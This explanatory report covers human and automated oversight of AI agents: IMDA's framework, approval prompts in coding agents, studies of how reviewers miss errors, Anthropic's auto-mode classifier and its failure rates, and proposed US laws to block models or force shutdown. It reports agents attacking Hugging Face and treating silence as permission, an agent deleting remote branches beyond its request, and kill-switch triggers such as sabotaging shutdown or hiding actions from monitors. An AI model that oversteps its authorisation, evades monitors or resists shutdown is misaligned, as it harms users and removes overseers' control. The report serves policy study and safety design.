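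IMDA starts with a risk assessment, in which the organisation considers how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake does more damage when the agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to undo. Mistakes are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, the task is complicated, or the agent reads material from outside the organisation, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. IMDA adds that some tasks don't suit agents and that ordinary software with fixed steps would do them better.

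The organisation should then decide which actions need a person's approval. IMDA suggests four grounds:

- High stakes. Examples are changes to sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, and anything that may trigger liability.
- Irreversibility. IMDA's examples include permanent deletion, payments and sending communications.
- Unusual behaviour, as when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
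- The user's own limits. A cautious user might ask to approve every purchase above a certain sum.

The third ground is the most technically demanding. An organisation can list its payments and deletions in advance, but to catch unusual behaviour it needs software that can distinguish it from normal behaviour and interrupt the agent in time.

Dayos, an automation company that contributed a case study, applied similar criteria to its own IT support. It scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs.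 The remaining 10%, which include security changes, are off limits to the agent. Dayos reports that the change saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, so readers cannot judge whether it sorted the requests correctly.

IMDA also advises on how to ask for approval. The request should be short and make the risk clear, because few people will read long logs. For a complicated task, editing the agent's plan may work better than accepting or rejecting it, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require a written reason. If nobody is available to answer, the system should refuse the action by default. By contrast, one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 40 seconds of silence from the others as permission to proceed.

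IMDA concedes that people cannot continuously watch every agent when an organisation runs many, and that reviewers tire and come to trust a system that is usually right. It therefore recommends checking reviewers by measuring how often they overrule the agent and how long they take. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without thought or that the agent makes few mistakes, so it is hard to interpret without a separate check on the agent's accuracy. Most tests of whether human approval catches errors have involved coding agents.

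### Permissions and responsibility in the framework

Checkpoints are less important where an agent cannot do much harm. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and granting access for a limited time or session. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA prefers limits in the software, such as blocking a tool, to instructions in the prompt, because an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction.

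Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. A central register should record each agent's identity and permissions, so that the organisation can trace an action to the right agent and remove agents it no longer needs. IMDA admits that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people at once or creates other agents.

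IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Within the organisation, it suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the usage policies. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore contributed the example of an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A named "use case owner" is responsible for whether the system is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain and monitor the system, and the employee who uses a draft must check and approve it.

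Outside suppliers are harder to manage. IMDA advises deployers to set terms for security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment or restrict the agent's access if the supplier will not provide enough information or control. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms with a model developer, but a small business usually has to accept the standard contract, which leaves it accountable for an agent it can barely inspect.

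Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* states that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour. No regulator can punish a company merely for leaving out a checkpoint that IMDA recommends. But after an accident, an injured person could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A court would not have to accept it as the standard of reasonable care, and IMDA calls it a living document that will keep changing.

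In early October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Singaporean officials were considering tighter rules, although no one had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent on the government's systems. Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) described the ministry's view that its current guidelines already cover agents. A week later, AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that IMDA had introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI. On November 4, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that work on safeguards and standards was continuing.

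### Approvals for a hiring agent

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job. Its agent confirms receipt of each one, scores the applicants against the job description, invites the best 20 to an interview and emails rejections to the other 480.

In the EU, the agent is clearly high-risk. The European Commission classifies as high-risk a system that scores applicants' answers and produces a ranking to determine who gets an interview, and another ranking tool even though recruiters can override it. Software that only confirms receipt or schedules interviews would be exempt, but this agent also scores answers, so it is not exempt.

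From December 2, 2027, the employer must assign a trained person to oversee the agent, with the power to disregard its scores, reverse its results and stop it. Article 14 does not expressly require this person to approve any of the 480 rejections, so a recruiter who watches a dashboard and has a working stop button might satisfy the wording. The employer would be safer with an approval step, because the oversight measures must suit the agent's autonomy and the risk to applicants, and reversing a rejection does little good once somebody else has the job. If the provider's instructions require approval before the emails go out, Article 26 makes that approval mandatory.

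The EU's older data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may already demand more. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that companies take cues from it. The regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, and it requires human intervention in some cases. An employer whose agent rejects people by itself therefore cannot simply wait for December 2027.

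IMDA's criteria are more definite. They include sending a communication as an example of an irreversible action, so a person should approve the rejections before the agent sends them. The framework's case study on X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, treats hiring as a high-impact field and keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, so a recruiter would approve both the list of 20 and the final choice. X0PA shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking and trains them to recognise the agents' weaknesses. For example, the agents may misread an unconventional career or produce a less confident evaluation of a candidate with little data. The confirmation emails are also communications, but a mistake in one does little harm, so the employer could reasonably let the agent send them.

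IMDA doesn't specify whether a recruiter may approve all 480 rejections with one click. Reviewing them individually, at one minute each, would take eight hours, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. If the recruiter approves the whole batch in five minutes, IMDA's check on response times should raise an alarm. As a compromise, the agent could handle rejections for an objective reason, such as a missing professional licence, with regular sampling, while the recruiter reviews applicants whom the agent marked down on judgement. This would resemble Dayos's tiers, though an employer in the EU would still need a competent overseer for the whole agent.

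## Approval prompts in coding agents: does human review work?

Much of the evidence on whether people look closely at what they approve comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% did so in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Anthropic says that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If each command needs approval, a developer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

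### How a permission prompt works

A permission prompt pauses the agent's loop after the model requests a tool and before the software carries out the request. The software displays the command, for example one that deletes a folder, and runs it only if the developer approves. After a refusal, the model has to find another way or ask what to do.

Reading the finished code does not replace this check. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or opening a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers.

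Developers can choose how often Claude Code interrupts them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default setting in which the agent reads and searches files freely but asks before it runs a command or changes a file. A developer who tires of these prompts can write an "allow rule" that lets a given type of command run without one. Another setting, which has the word "dangerously" in its name, skips all prompts. A developer can also confine the agent to a sandbox, where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to configure and causes problems when the agent needs internet access.

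Anthropic later added "auto mode", in which a second AI system approves or blocks the riskier actions instead of the developer. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Developers on those plans must now change a setting to approve actions themselves.

### How often developers approve

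Before the change, users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article gave 93%, and neither article states how many prompts or users its figure covers. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic finds it more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. However, a plan gives a developer more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, which partly explains the gap.

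Many developers had stopped reviewing commands. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for commands, and Anthropic considers many of these rules to allow anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and the company's public API. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, as Blockchain News reported. These automatic approval figures cover all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the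 work the agent does after each user message), compared with about 5% for new users.

Experienced users therefore seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. They approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often while the agent works. This may be better supervision, since a person who interrupts has noticed a problem without being prompted. The Decoder was more skeptical because experienced users don't intervene much more often, and still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

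The trend also has more ordinary explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their taste as they get to know it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, because those who had a bad experience may have quit earlier. And interruptions are not always about safety. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, took an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested.

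### A deletion that looked like the request

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went too far. According to Anthropic's published account of one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a software project. The agent listed the branches on a remote server, picked some out by a pattern and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

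Anthropic doesn't say whether the user saw an approval prompt. With the default settings of the time, one would have appeared before the command ran. It would have shown the command, including some sign that the branches were on the remote server, but probably not who else was using them or that the agent had guessed what "old" meant. A user who has just asked for a clean-up expects a command that deletes branches, so a quick glance would have given little reason to refuse. A prompt in plain language, with the number of branches and a warning that colleagues shared them, would have given the user a better chance of catching the mistake.

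### Experiments on reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to test how well people notice a dangerous command. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

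Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. The difference still fits what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests wear down a reviewer's attention until approval becomes a reflex. This can go unnoticed for a long time because most actions approved by reflex are harmless.

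The study has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, so the catch rate among developers protecting their own databases may well be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product.

Research on automation bias partly supports that doubt. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. The studies that did find the bias among experts on realistic tasks had much weaker evidence. Five of the nine studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

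Effort also affects whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Permission prompts combine these conditions. Approving takes one keystroke, while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead, and people who use coding agents all day presumably think well of them.

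Programmers also miss errors in work they are trying to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, heart activity and on-screen actions of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes code with a defect those checks did not detect. Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

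In interviews with 12 other people before the experiment, some said they checked less once the AI had succeeded several times. One said they noticed this only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. A dangerous command produces no such visible error before it runs, and by the time one appears, the data may already be gone.

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's commands as closely. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so warnings may not be enough. But the survey relies on self-reports and cannot show which came first. Developers who approve freely may use agents more and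 therefore hear of more incidents. The sample was also not representative. Respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed them suspiciously fast.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, studied human oversight before coding agents were in wide use. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. It argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm. A reviewer's presence makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, so the agency never has to show that the system is good enough to use. When the system later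 injures someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer who failed to stop it.

Green proposed putting the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

The evidence from coding agents supports the premise about reviewers fairly well. It also shows how blame could shift to them. After an accident, the log may show that a developer approved the command that caused it, but not that this was the eightieth approval request that afternoon. A deployer could present the log as proof of human control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is open to the same objection, because its only requirement on automation bias is that reviewers be aware of it.

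It is harder to establish that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because that depends on what would happen without the reviewer. If a company would deploy the agent anyway, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is better than nobody. The reviewer does harm if the company would otherwise have chosen a safer system or a stronger safeguard. Green was writing about government agencies deciding whether to use a tool on the public. Those agencies can realistically reject the tool, and the people affected have no say. By contrast, a developer who runs an agent on a personal project bears most of the risk and can switch it off.

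Weak review can also be improved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult cases in which oversight matters most. But it treats the quality of oversight as something an organisation can measure and improve, for example with interfaces that direct attention to the important part of a request. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, since a deployer could measure its own staff's catch rate as Anthropic measured its testers'.

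### Automated reviewers

Auto mode removes the person from most decisions. The agent can read files without approval. It can also edit files within the project, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Before nearly every other action, an AI model called a classifier judges whether the action is safe.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. The model reasons about the case at length only when the filter flags an action. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the human.

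The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that a claim in them, such as that the user had already agreed, could not lead the classifier to approve a command. The classifier also doesn't receive the web pages or files that the agent has read, which a separate filter screens for hidden instructions.

Auto mode has a serious weakness in judging what the user has consented to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the user had said. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The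 branch deletions involved the same kind of error, although Anthropic expects auto mode to block that action.

The 17% is not directly comparable with the 11% that auto mode missed in the experiment with paid testers, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while the 52 actions came from real work and often looked like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. Anthropic collected some of the 52 because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch actions of this kind. The company says that auto mode may be a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

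Data from ordinary use tentatively favour auto mode. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical of all sessions.

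An outside company, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research, also tested the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of Apollo's findings to strengthen the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept part of its test set secret, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had merely patched the examples it had seen. However, Anthropic arranged the test itself.

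An automated reviewer also cannot be accountable in the way a person can. If it approves a harmful command, responsibility falls on the model's developer, the deployer or the user, none of whom looked at the command. Automation can therefore reduce accidents without resolving Green's question of who is accountable for them.

### Limits that do not depend on judgement

Some restrictions work without any reviewer. An agent without the password to a live database cannot delete it. Auto mode has "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead with one, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hard denies are less reliable than withholding the password, because the classifier still has to detect that an action falls under the rule.

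In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes a stricter division of labour. A responsible person, such as a finance director, writes a mandate with a purpose, an expiry date and precise limits. One limit might be that the company must keep enough cash for six months. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software first checks it against those limits. An AI model then looks for violations of the mandate's purpose that the fixed rules miss, but it cannot overrule a refusal by the software. The system stops any action outside the mandate and sends it to a named person with the agent's reasons. It also records each decision, which would help an auditor establish who authorised what.

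The proposal is untested, and Haryanto leaves several parts of the design for later work. It is also easier to apply to spending than to programming, because software can check a cash limit, but nobody can list in advance every command that might damage a software project.

Reviewers need to catch fewer mistakes in advance when an agent's actions can be undone. A company can have its agent work on a copy of a database, or delay a deletion for a day, so that people can correct errors after seeing their effects. This suits the reviewers that Dissanayake and colleagues observed, who were much better at noticing visible failures than hidden ones. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were about agents staying within limits, showing what they are doing or letting people undo it.

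### Reviewing fewer actions

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance that takes a similar view about where to use people. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* refers to "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions as their use scales". It also lists the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that weaken oversight.

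In its draft, the Board still suggests human approval for high-risk actions and for steps beyond the agent's original task. It also suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. Firms should investigate reviewers who always agree with the agent. Machines may do most of the continuous monitoring, but the firm and its staff remain accountable.

The final version, published on October 15, went further by telling firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to the Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance is not binding, and firms choose the triggers themselves.

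Reviewing fewer actions can catch more of the harmful ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. A person who reviews them all and catches 20% of the harmful ones stops one and lets four through. Now suppose only 20 of the actions are irreversible, and these include four of the five harmful ones. A person who reviews only those 20 and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them stops 3.6 on average. On average, 1.4 harmful actions then get through, including the one that nobody reviewed.

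| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 20 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among those reviewed | 5 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 90% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 1 | 3.6 |
| Harmful actions let through | 4 | 1.4 |
| Irreversible harmful actions let through | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The advantage is larger for irreversible harm, assuming that the person who reviews everything is equally likely to catch each harmful action. The shorter list also leaves time to examine each action carefully. Reviewing 1,000 actions for 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, while reviewing 20 actions for five minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes.

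The 90% catch rate is the most optimistic assumption in the example, since no study described here found reviewers that good. But if the 20 actions include four of the five harmful ones, the selective reviewer only has to catch more than 25% of those to do better than the one who reviews everything. The choice of actions matters more than the catch rate. If the 20 included only one of the five harmful actions, even a reviewer with a 90% catch rate would let 4.1 through on average, slightly more than the tired reviewer who looked at all 1,000.

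## Proposals to let governments hold back an AI model

A government can also impose a checkpoint on the developer by stopping it from training, using or selling a model. One such decision covers every agent that would run on the model, so officials do not face the stream of requests that wears down people who approve individual commands. But they have to judge the model before they know how customers will use it, and a mistake affects all of them.

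In June 2026, the US Commerce Department held back two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by putting export controls on them. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method allowed the model to find security weaknesses and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The models were off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

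### Amodei's outline of a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already arguing that month that government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

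On November 30, Amodei published an early outline of a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. The outline instead has five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a more general power to control the pace.

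A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, whenever it started training the model or using it internally. A rule requiring assessment only before release would not have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would work inside each company, judge whether its safety practices are adequate and check that the company follows them as described. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

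If a model presented an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its commercial release, its training or its use inside the company. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

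The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei describes a range of such uses. At one end, companies have for years had models write code that filters training data. At the other, a future model might build its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervening in the process or understanding it. He thinks building models without human involvement could become possible soon and that no company should do it.

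To keep companies away from that extreme, Amodei proposes that after a company develops a model "with significantly greater capabilities", it wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As worded, the proposal would still let the company sell the model or use it for safety research during the wait.

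This wait would depend only on whether officials decide that a model is significantly more capable than the last one, while the blocking power depends on a finding that the model is dangerous. The capability test could still cause disputes, since a company might divide a large advance into several small ones and argue that none of them triggers the wait.

Amodei favours managing the general pace of development by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is probably simpler to enforce, because an inspector can measure computing power more easily than the adequacy of a safety measure. But it would also slow research that poses little danger.

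### The Senate draft

Senators were negotiating their own proposal to let the government block AI models before Amodei published this outline. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

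The talks involved Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and senior Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By September 14 they had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The reported power applies to the release of a model, so if the final text goes no further, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without government approval.

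The draft would also override state AI laws, a step Amodei mostly opposes. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a federal law should primarily set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Even if companies comply with the new law, he wants them to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, which is a negligence standard rather than strict liability.

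### The House "kill switch" bill

The House proposal is more definite because its text is public. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23, 2026. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

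An order is possible only once the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
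- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is far broader than the others. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but does not limit the term to them. Read literally, the term might even cover an agent that buys eggs without being asked. The department's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown over such a minor incident, but officials would have a lot of discretion.

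In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that, for kill switch proposals in general, it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The House text specifies who gives the order, but it is much less clear about when, because of its loss-of-control clause.

An order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A wrongful shutdown could therefore last for weeks before a judge ruled on it, and even a short one could hurt businesses that depend on the model.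 The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider gradual measures, such as slowing the model down or moving essential services to an earlier version.

Coverage depends on money as well as risk. The system must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The company must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released this year could not be covered until next year, however dangerous it was. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

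Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The attack began in a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters were probably not thinking of this case. The department could argue that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company's computers. Even if that argument succeeded, the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it, and OpenAI would have had another 15 days to report it.

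In late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He will then join the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House, where he will be better placed to try again if it lapses. Like Amodei, he would reject a federal law that prevents states from going further. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

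### Anthropic's texts and the threshold for catastrophe

Anthropic set out its position in a June 2026 framework, before the Senate talks became public. The framework would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose what they find and answer to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder reported that developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers.

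Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz. Existing state rules would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that a federal law should override state law only on the safety matters it covers, leaving states free to regulate subjects such as child safety.

Anthropic followed the framework in October with a draft bill that reportedly sets the threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The financial figure is ten times the one in the House bill. The figures for human harm are harder to compare, because "casualties" can include injured people and the House bill counts only deaths.

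One objection to a threshold this high is that it excludes most of the harm agents do. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face or the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and neither is known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage, so a law that required harm on that scale would not have applied to either.

The objection is weaker if a law applies the threshold to what a model could do, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would then meet it before hurting anybody. One reason to keep drastic powers for extreme cases is that a government that could halt a model over any serious fault would have great power over companies and their customers. Another is that ordinary liability can deal with smaller losses, although this is doubtful when victims cannot identify the company or prove its fault.

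The powers described so far differ considerably in who uses them and when they end:

| | Who decides | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Commerce Department | Report of a way around safeguards | About 20 days |
| Amodei's blocking power | The government, through a set process | Unacceptable risk to the public | Presumably while the risk lasts |
| Amodei's waiting period | Automatic, though an agency can extend it | Significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first |
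| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | A model judged unsafe | Unsettled in September |
| House bill | Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | No expiry date |

Only the waiting period starts without an official's decision, so it is harder for a government to misuse or neglect.

### How much time a wait would buy

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and Amodei said it may lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors while they work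 on safety. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its share price had since dipped below the initial $83.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Meanwhile, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei did not say how many were serious.

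The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. It found that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The main reason is that staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run that starts in January should produce a better model than the one that would have started in November.

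Repeating the wait would lengthen the delay. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, those delays would grow to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous.

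Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same computer model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of AI. It is still modest because researchers continue their work using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

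In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By these estimates, his longer wait would gain about four months. The estimates are very uncertain. Both sets come from the same computer model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

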